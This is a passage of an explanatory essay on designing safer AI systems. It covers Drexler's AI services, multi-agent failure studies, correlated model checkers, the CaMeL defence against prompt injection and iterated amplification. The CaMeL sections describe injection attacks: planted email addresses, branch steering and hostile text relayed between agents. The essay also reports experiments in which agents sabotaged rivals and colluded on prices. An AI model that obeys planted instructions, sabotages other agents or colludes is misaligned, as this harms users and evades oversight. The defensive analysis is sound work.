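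None of these methods restores fault containment. The parts still add their results to a shared stream of numbers, so an error in one part reaches everything downstream.

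## Drexler's forecast of AI as separate services, tested against today's agents

Researchers who want separable parts could treat each whole network as one part of a larger system, rather than build separate parts inside a network. The engineer Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to develop this way. He set out the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), nearly four years before the release of ChatGPT.

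### Many services in place of one agent

Most writers on AI risk had pictured a superintelligent system as one agent, a program that pursues its own goals across every subject and rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler thought they had modelled it too closely on a human mind. He asked instead what AI systems do for people, and forecast a growing collection of services that would together cover every task, which he called comprehensive AI services. In one of his examples, a translation service could surpass every human translator. It might need to know a great deal about the world to do so, but its job would still be to turn one text into another.

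A fixed set of services could not handle new tasks, so Drexler counted developing new services as a service too. Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its operating theatres. One AI service could turn the request into a specification, others could gather data, train a model and test it, and people could approve each stage. The finished scheduler would not need to be able to learn new jobs, because the development services have that ability. The development services could also improve AI development tools, so progress could accelerate without any program modifying itself.

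Drexler accepted that neural networks were opaque and might stay so. He wanted to place controls at the boundaries between services, where developers decide what information and resources each one gets. A translation service with no access to email cannot send any, whatever it computes. A bounded task also gives engineers a requirement to test against. Separate services can check one another's work, and Drexler argued that collusion among them would be easy to disrupt. People could monitor development without taking part in its fastest steps, so supervision need not slow it down.

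Drexler thought AI services would make powerful agents easier to control but would not solve the problem. He also thought services could help bad actors or make a dangerous agent easier to build. He left open what conditions would keep a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

### Whether buyers would prefer an agent

Customers might not want separate services, though. An agent that does a whole job saves its user from passing results between programs, and it can use what it finds in one step in all the others. Joint training can also fit each skill to the others, which is why it helped the robot arms of 2016 and why Tesla merged its stages. If integrated agents do the same work better or more cheaply, firms that sell them will outcompete firms that sell bounded services, and the safety benefits of those services will be lost.

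Drexler replied that a general agent offers no compelling value. He argued that agents and services organise similar functions in different ways, so a set of services can do whatever the agent can. He accepted end-to-end training, which he considered powerful but bounded in scope, because a developer can train one service end to end and still combine it with others. He also saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. A company may gain a lot from having AI design its products quickly, but its directors can still decide which business to be in, with advice from AI.

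How well this reply works depends on the boundaries between services. Splitting tasks does little harm when they interact only weakly, in Simon's sense. But if one task depends on the details of another, a narrow interface discards information that the next service needs, as the link between perception and prediction did in Tempe. Drexler could not settle by argument which kind of task is more common, but the systems developers have built since 2019 provide some evidence.

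### The 2024 case for compound systems

Five years after Drexler's report, the trend seemed to support his forecast. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an article on Berkeley's AI research blog, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) observed that more and more of the best results came from what they called compound AI systems, which combine several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search tool or an ordinary program. Google's AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million candidate programs per contest problem and then filtered them. AlphaGeometry paired a language model, which suggested additions to a geometry diagram, with a conventional program that worked out what followed from them. The group's colleagues at the software company Databricks found that 60% of applications built on language models used retrieval, in which a search component finds relevant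 documents and adds them to the model's prompt.

Building a system around an existing model can be cheaper than training a better model. In a hypothetical example from the article, a model solves 30% of contest problems, and tripling its training budget raises that to 35%. Sampling many answers from the original model and testing each one might raise it to 80%.

A system can also use information newer than its model's training data, and it lets developers enforce permissions. A model trained on all of a company's files might reveal any of them to any user, but developers can restrict the search component to files that the user may open. They can also filter the model's output or check its facts against other sources. Zaharia and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to guarantee through training alone that a model will avoid a given behaviour.

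Zaharia and colleagues expected compound systems to remain a leading design even as models improved. Their points about permissions and filtering are close to Drexler's case for controls at the boundaries. But the main component in most of their examples is a general language model, not a narrow service. In ChatGPT Plus, the model already decided when to call the web browser or the image generator. They also cited self-driving cars as a field where most of the best systems had many specialised parts, but developers have since merged many of those parts.

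### Functions that moved into the model

Developers often build a function in the software around a model and later train the model to perform it. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces several examples.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had two separate networks. The policy network proposed promising moves, and the value network estimated who was likely to win from a given position. A search program used both to look ahead. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero replaced the pair with one network that produced both outputs. After 72 hours of training, it beat AlphaGo, which had trained for months, by 100 games to 0.

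Merging the two networks doesn't fully explain AlphaGo Zero's improvement, because it also learned entirely from playing against itself, without human games. The search program stayed outside the merged network, and engineers could still read the network's list of moves and its estimate of the winner. But it became harder to fix one function without affecting the other, since retraining the network to judge positions better could now change the moves it proposed.

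Chain-of-thought prompting was also built into models through training. Users had found that language models solved harder problems when the prompt told them to reason step by step. That instruction was a component outside the model, which anyone could read, edit or leave out. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model, announced in 2024, to reason this way without being told. People can still read the reasoning when a company shows it, but no designer specifies what each step must contain. As with the explanations from Tesla's driving network, the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

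Retrieval has only partly moved into the model. A model called OneGen does the work of both the search and answering components, using its own internal representation of the question to find documents. The documents remain in a separate store, so a developer can still control which ones the model can retrieve for a user's question.

Researchers have also moved a safety component into the model itself. They first learned to find the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and to strengthen or weaken it with a separate adjustment while the model ran. They later developed "circuit breakers", which use the same idea during training so that the model's own processing breaks off when it starts towards a harmful answer. Schiestle and Imbrie report that this resisted attacks better than training a model to refuse. Someone who steals a model can leave out an external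 filter but would have to alter the model itself to remove a circuit breaker. However, the developer can no longer test or replace the safeguard separately from the model.

These cases fit Sutton's account, but Schiestle and Imbrie describe a cycle in which each new model also leads people to build new systems around it. Training can replace a component that makes up for a weakness in the model, such as a prompt that tells it to reason. Developers have a lasting reason to keep information such as this morning's news or a particular user's permissions outside the model, because training cannot supply it.

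### Scaffolds in 2026

The conventional programs around agents, called scaffolds, are changing in the same uneven way. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a scaffold contains assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these go out of date. The company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers made the scaffold clear that text and start afresh. They had to reconsider this fix with Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists problems that remain even with a ready-made scaffold, such as where a long-running agent should run and whether it can resume after an interruption.

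Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem provide an unusually good comparison. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

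Anthropic solved this with Prove2Me, a platform that recorded how each statement split into smaller ones and which of them still needed proof. Every statement and its proof had a separate file. This is close to Parnas's information hiding, because an agent could rely on a statement without reading its proof. Proved statements also have the semantic modularity that MYCIN's uncertain rules lacked, since no later addition can make them false.

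Two months later Anthropic repeated the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers with general tools: a command line, a file editor, a shared code repository and a shared database. The lead split up the work, and the agents used the database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the September team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

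Unlike the first team, the second received a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 smaller results already proved in September. It also ran on a newer, better model, so the comparison can't show how much of Prove2Me's work the model took over. It does show that agents can now organise a very large project with general tools, given a good starting plan.

As the scaffold's instructions became simpler, it placed more elaborate controls on what the agents could affect. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine, with no internet access and a gateway as its only outside connection. A separate model checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed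 the agents' actions afterwards.

Drexler was right that people would assemble broad abilities from many running programs and that AI would take over much of its own development. He was mostly wrong in expecting those programs to be narrow. The 1,000 agents were copies of one general model, and any helper could have done any other's job. Instructions kept each helper to its task, and a virtual machine kept it off the internet. The safety benefits Drexler described therefore still apply where a boundary enforces them, but they no longer come from the parts being narrow. Some newer designs, such as CaMeL, tighten those boundaries further.

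### How teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues at Berkeley collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work in seven popular frameworks for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). In one framework, ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company. Experts read 150 of the records closely to define 14 kinds of failure, and a language model labelled the full set. The systems whose success the team measured failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks.

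About 44% of the failures came from the system's design, for example when agents repeated finished steps or did not recognise when to stop. Another 32% arose between agents, such as when one did not ask for clarification it needed. The remaining 24% were checking failures, where a team stopped too early or approved bad work. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to fix them all, since even an organisation of very capable people can fail if it is badly structured.

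This has partly changed with newer models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents each had to translate the same program into a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Agents of every generation soon began sabotaging one another, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down a rival's work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The better model helped the agents end the conflict, but it did not prevent the conflict from starting.

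How much the tasks depend on one another also matters. When several agents search software for security flaws, one agent's missed flaw doesn't harm another's search. When Anthropic ran such a search, independent agents found about as many flaws per token in the main code as a team that coordinated through a forum.

Building a game together was much harder. Teams of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy game, and the older models abandoned many of their changes because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by barely working together. Each agent kept mostly to its own files, which in effect divided the program into modules with one owner each. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Every team's game was bad, even when the agents coordinated well.

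Dividing information among agents can also lead to worse decisions. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these together pointed to the better option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of trials, and groups running the other models in only 17% to 36%. A group can therefore fail even if each agent has the knowledge its contract requires, because no agent passes on the decisive facts.

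Errors spread when one agent accepts another's output without checking it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability, in which the later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. In a second case, the agents criticised one another's estimates, and the group dropped a minority view that was correct. These are single cases, but they present a problem for designers, because criticism intended to catch weak claims can also eliminate correct ones.

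*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies Leveson's point about component interaction accidents to such systems. It proposes placing checks at the handoffs and ensuring that information about the wider consequences reaches someone who can act on it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that feedback between agents can create new failures and make familiar ones more common. A developer therefore cannot assume that an error rate measured for one agent alone will hold when that agent works with others.

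These failures can be hard to trace. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing agent teams, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal. Judges reading the same final answer also disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Tempe investigators had an easier task in one respect, because each stage of Uber's software produced a fixed kind of output that they could compare with what was on the road.

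| Property | Services as Drexler described them | Agent teams in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable intermediate results | Good where services exchange ordinary documents | Partial: people can read the messages, but agents may leave out what matters |
| Part-by-part testing | Strong: each service has a bounded task | Weak: a general agent has no complete specification, and teams fail in new ways |
| Fault containment | Partial: depends on checks between services | Weak between agents, good at the walls of a virtual machine |
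| Local repair | Good: developers can replace one service | Good for prompts and tools, weak for the model they all share |
| Limited authority | Strong: each service gets only what its task needs | Strong where the scaffold enforces it, otherwise weak |
| Traceable failure | Good if services record what they exchange | Partial: logs exist, but many failed runs look normal |

### Checkers that fail together

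Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on an early version of the game project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. One agent flooding it with automatic requests would have been a nuisance, but many copies did so and made the system nearly useless. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

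This is common-cause failure, which Brooks's layers also had when they all relied on the same sonars. It matters most when a developer adds a second agent to check the first. Suppose two checkers each miss one fault in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault only one time in 10,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading passage in the training data of both.

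1. The shared cause makes both miss the fault with probability 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002.
2. Each checker also misses faults for its own separate reasons, with probability 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.
3. Both miss for separate reasons with probability 0.008 × 0.008 = 0.000064.
4. The total is 0.002064, or about once in 485.

The pair is about 20 times worse than it would be if the two checkers failed independently, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a third checker hardly helps if the same cause affects it too.

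| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 485 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |

Using models from different companies may not fully avoid this, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong options to choose from, random errors would match a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more options, they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

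Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Better models make fewer mistakes, so a pair of them may still miss less in total, but developers should not expect the benefit of adding a second model to grow as fast as the models' accuracy.

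Kim and colleagues' 60% figure measures how often two wrong answers match, not how often two models go wrong on the same question, so it is different from the "fifth" in the worked example. It still matters for any system that treats agreement as a sign of correctness, because such a system cannot detect matching errors. They found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

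Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the second quantity. Nine models from seven families had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at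 most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Human readers also disagreed on some of these items, so an "error" could be a reasonable minority reading. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. In the worked example, the checkers share a fifth of their misses, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. If Kohli's correlation of 0.391 applied to two checkers that each miss one fault in 100, both would miss about one fault in 250. It may not apply, because his judges were wrong on about a third of the items, and rare mistakes could be either more or less correlated than common ones.

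The form of the question also affects how often models' errors match. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), three strong models from different companies matched on more than 75% of their shared errors when they had to choose a candidate, compared with 50% expected by chance. When models could decline to choose, their errors matched less often than expected by chance. A checker that can report "unknown" may therefore be more useful than one that must always give a verdict. Zheng and colleagues wanted a perception module to have a similar option.

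*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making agents reliable by splitting work into steps and relying on consensus among several agents at each step. This should remove errors that vary between attempts. It does little about a misunderstanding that every agent shares, and unanimous agreement can make the mistake look more certain. In Kohli's test, when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

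Drexler relied on services to check one another, and he worried more that they would collude than that they would happen to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's experiments give some reason for that worry. Between three and eight Claude agents played competing sellers. Those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one matched prices by watching the public listings. Repeated rounds among similar agents with a common interest in high prices are close to ideal conditions for collusion, and Drexler argued that designers could choose conditions that make it harder. But designers can't prevent shared mistakes by cutting off communication, because two checkers can miss the same fault without any contact.

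The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. This is worth doing, though Kohli's seven families show how little independence it may provide. A checker that works in a different way can provide much more. Lean accepts or rejects a proof by fixed logical rules, so agents that share a misconception cannot get an invalid step past it, however many of them there are. Lean cannot check whether a theorem means what its authors intended, so for the September proof Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the agents had proved the standard statement of Fermat's theorem. No such checker exists for a legal opinion or a fantasy game, so developers who use agents for such work still depend on people or other models to find mistakes.

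## CaMeL, a design that limits what a deceived agent can do

Lean can check a proof, but no program can reliably tell an honest email from a deceptive one. An agent that handles someone's correspondence has to read messages from strangers, some of whom may want to control it. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called CaMeL. They assumed that strangers would sometimes fool the model that reads their messages, and used conventional software to restrict what the agent could then do.

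### How text turns into an instruction

A language model receives the user's request and the documents it is working on as a single stream of text. Nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from other content, so the model can follow a sentence in an email as if the user had written it. The programmer Simon Willison named this problem prompt injection. His *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to delete all of its user's messages.

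Drexler's translation service gives an attacker little authority to misuse, but an assistant is harder to restrict. Its users want it to read their mail, open their files and send messages, and an attacker can misuse those same permissions. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that an attacker could make an agent do anything it can do for its user.

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, or have a second model screen text before the first one reads it. Both reduce successful attacks, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that this makes catching 99% of attacks a failing grade in security. A screening model may also share the blind spots of the model it protects, as Kohli's nine judges did.

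### Two models and an interpreter

Willison's 2023 design used two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and controls the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model can pass on the quarantined model's results only by name, without reading them.

CaMeL keeps both models and adds an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out the plan:

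1. The privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs this program. When a line needs a fact from a document, the interpreter gives the document to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set form, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
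4. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the action and the tags on its inputs and then allows or refuses it.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of tagging, called information-flow tracking, since the 1970s. The rules for combining tags are simple. If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

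CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". In computer security, a capability is a token that identifies a resource and lets its holder use it in a particular way. A program that holds a token for one file can open that file and no other, and it cannot forge more tokens. CaMeL's tags are a looser version of capabilities, since they travel with the data and take effect only when a policy checks them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies capabilities to agents that write code.

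### Sending Bob his document

In an example from the CaMeL paper, which Willison reproduces, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. Suppose an attacker has planted text in the notes to substitute another address for Bob's. The table traces the request under a policy that allows email only to addresses the user already trusts.

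| Step in the program | What the interpreter records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | The notes are untrusted | Allowed |
| Extract the document's name | The name came from the notes | The quarantined model returns a name |
| Extract Bob's address | The address came from the notes | The quarantined model returns the attacker's address |
| Fetch the document | Who may read it | Allowed |
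| Send the document to the address | The recipient came from the notes | Refused, or referred to the user |

The privileged model never reads the notes, so the planted text can't add a step to the program. In Willison's 2023 design, the document would still have gone to the attacker, because sending it was part of the plan and nothing checked the address. CaMeL's policy blocks sending the document to the attacker.

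The tag does not show that the address is false, though, because Bob's real address would have come from the same notes with the same tag. Unless the policy can check the address against a list of trusted contacts, the agent has to refuse or ask the user even when there is no attack.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first, control-flow integrity, means that every action belongs to a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted text may affect which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but it cannot add a branch. Second, the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call.

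This holds even if nobody understands either model. If an attacker fully controls the quarantined model, it can still only return values. The privileged model may write a bad program by mistake, but the policies apply to that program too. Engineers have to trust the interpreter, the tags, the policies and the user's request, and they can inspect all four. Run-time assurance protected the X-62A in a similar way.

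The guarantee doesn't cover whether the values are true. An attacker who changed the document's name in the notes but not the address could make the agent send Bob a different document, and no policy would block this if Bob is allowed to read it. A lie in an email can also end up in the agent's summary of that email.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses a harder case, in which the user tells the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, but an attacker has replaced the file. The agent does what the user asked when it follows the attacker's instructions. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the threats they set out to stop.

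A plan can also be so broad that control-flow integrity offers little protection. When Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL a task that involved following a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. Attacks on this task succeeded when the policies were off, even though the agent always followed its plan.

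| Property | Ordinary agent with tools | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Readable intermediate results | Partial: people can read the actions, but no plan limits them | Strong: people can read the program and the source of each value |
| Part-by-part testing | Weak: the model both reads and decides | Good for the interpreter and policies, weak for the models |
| Fault containment | Weak: planted text can affect every later action | Partial: planted text cannot add actions, but false values can spread |
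| Local repair | Good for tools and prompts, weak for the model | Good: developers can change one policy or replace one model |
| Limited authority | Weak: the model can use any tool it has at any time | Strong if the policies and tags are right |
| Traceable failure | Partial: logs show what the agent did | Good: tags lead from a bad value to its source |

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a widely used test of such defences, has 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, chat, banking and travel. Testers plant instructions in the data the agent reads and count how often it carries them out. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) list CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o alongside their own measurements of an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies off and then on.

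| Model and tasks | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all tasks | None | 83% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, all tasks | CaMeL | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, banking | CaMeL without policies | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, banking | CaMeL with policies | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, banking | CaMeL without policies | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, banking | CaMeL with policies | 38% | 0 of 357 |

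In banking, the separation between the models provides most of the protection. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack required an action that a program for the user's task would never contain. The policies deal with the rest, but they cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half.

Other figures for completed tasks vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early result of 67%. In a rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. That description is too generous given these figures.

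CaMeL also costs more to run. Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that it uses 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task, although the medians in their table give 1.8 and 2.2 times. The averages are higher, at 3.6 and 6.1 times, because some tasks need far more tokens than others.

Stopping every attack in AgentDojo is weaker evidence than it sounds. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also cut the attack rate to zero, using a model that rewrote each tool's output to remove suspicious text, and their agent still completed 74% of ordinary tasks. But when they tested this filter against an attacker that adapted to it, some attacks got through. In 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks in their version of the test with no added defence, but warned that adaptive attackers have beaten every frontier model tested at scale. The case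 for CaMeL therefore depends on its structure, since a perfect score against a fixed set of attacks doesn't distinguish it from a good filter.

### Tasks that need reading before planning

CaMeL works best when the agent can plan the whole job before reading anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions solves it for any data. Sending Bob his document is data-independent because the same steps work for any name and address. The task "Complete the tasks due today on my to-do list" depends on the data because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

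Their own system, FIDES, plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted text from the planner and can have a quarantined model extract a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to insert an instruction. Under the same strict policies, FIDES completed 16% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's o1 model.

An agent that operates a computer through its screen seems to need to read that screen constantly. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five calls in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved, the protected version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

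Adding branches also gives an attacker more to exploit. Foerster and colleagues showed that misleading content on a web page could make the quarantined model misreport what was on the screen, which sent the program down a branch that suited the attacker. They call this branch steering. Policies help little here because a click, unlike an action such as "send money", has no fixed meaning to write a rule about. Using a second model to check the screen did not reliably stop these attacks.

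### Policies, and the people who have to approve things

Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through and is nervous about asking ordinary users to do it.

Strict policies also block legitimate work. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo without attacks, and both CaMeL and their extension of it blocked 17 of the 97 tasks. The agent could ask the user to approve blocked actions, but people who see many requests start approving them without reading. Tallam and Miller would let the agent read ordinary data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before changes within the user's own files, and require stronger approval for payments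 and outgoing email. This would mean fewer requests, but a tired user could still approve the wrong payment.

CaMeL's policies also apply to one action at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule about the whole job, such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, maps the possible paths through the privileged model's program and checks such rules before anything runs. In one test it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had designed the plans to be beyond CaMeL's abilities, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often agents need it.

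### When one protected agent instructs another

In compound AI systems, one agent often delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. A coordinator gave instructions to the other two, one of which read a database while the other sent messages. The researchers asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data elsewhere.

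The first agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator's request to the messaging agent included the summary with the planted text. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and planned an extra email to the attacker.

In assume-guarantee terms, CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity on the assumption that the request is trustworthy, and the coordinator broke that assumption. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove more generally that if any tool in such a team returns untrusted data, and the agents are free to pass results along in their requests, the team lacks control-flow integrity even when every member has it.

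Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner has no access to the contents of the data channel. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a second benchmark, protecting each agent separately reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and about 0.9 points.

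### Proofs and products

CaMeL's interpreter has gaps in how it tracks data. Garby and colleagues point out that a program can leak a secret through a step it skips. Suppose a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL leaves it untagged because the step that changes it never ran. The code that restarts failed programs also sits outside the part of CaMeL that does the tracking, so repeated failures can reveal a secret bit by bit.

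They therefore wrote a new language for agents and proved in Lean that a secret cannot affect what an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. The proof applies to the interpreter that runs the agent. Their agent can also approve a particular use of untrusted data in its plan, before reading the data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models went wrong, both on the task with the replaced payment file. Blocking all use of untrusted files stops that attack, but it also stops honest payments of the same kind.

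Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced in May 2026 that FIDES, which tracks information flow, was available in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Google Cloud uses a different design, which compares each proposed action with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Such rules are easier to write than CaMeL's policies, but an attacker may be able to mislead the system's judgement of whether an action fits the user's intent.

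In Google's browser agent, Gemini in Chrome, the model that plans also reads web pages. Ben Naim (2026) reports in *Google Chrome Prompt Injection* that Google acknowledges this leaves the model open to prompt injection and has put five layers of protection around it. Foerster and colleagues' results suggest one reason why Google lets the planning model read pages, since a browser agent that planned everything in advance would probably fail at many tasks that customers expect it to do.

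## Splitting hard questions into easy ones so that people can check the answers

CaMeL can stop an agent from emailing a document to a stranger, but it cannot verify that the agent's report is true. If a city asks a model which of two transit systems to build, people may not know whether the advice was good until the trains have run for ten years. Some researchers therefore want to split up the question as well as the machine, an approach called factored cognition. If an answer is too hard to judge directly, but the question breaks down into smaller ones whose answers people can check, they can check those and rely on the large answer.

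### A person with many assistants

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person works with several copies of a model. To compare the transit systems, she might ask one copy to estimate construction costs, another to forecast how many people would use each line and another to look for risks. She then weighs their answers, which involves value judgements as well as facts. Training repeats a cycle:

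1. The person receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the model answers it. After several subquestions, the person combines the answers into a final one.
3. A second model learns from records of these sessions to choose subquestions and combine answers as the person does, so that she need not take part in every session.
4. The second model and copies of the first produce many more questions with final answers. The first model learns to give those final answers directly, without the steps in between.
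5. The cycle starts again with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can correctly answer only the questions she could have answered alone. The model learns from those answers and can then help her with slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

In one of the tests, the model receives a table that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and has to work out where a number ends up after, for example, 40 moves. The question splits into two: which number it reaches after 20 moves, and which number that one reaches after 20 more. Once the model can handle 20 moves, two of its answers combine to make a training example for 40.

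The model learned all five tasks in the experiment almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split each task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting in place of a person, because every task had a known way of being split. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real problems.

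Questions are split only during training. The finished model answers in one go and may use a completely different method from the person's. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient, but it also means that an inspector has no subanswers to read.

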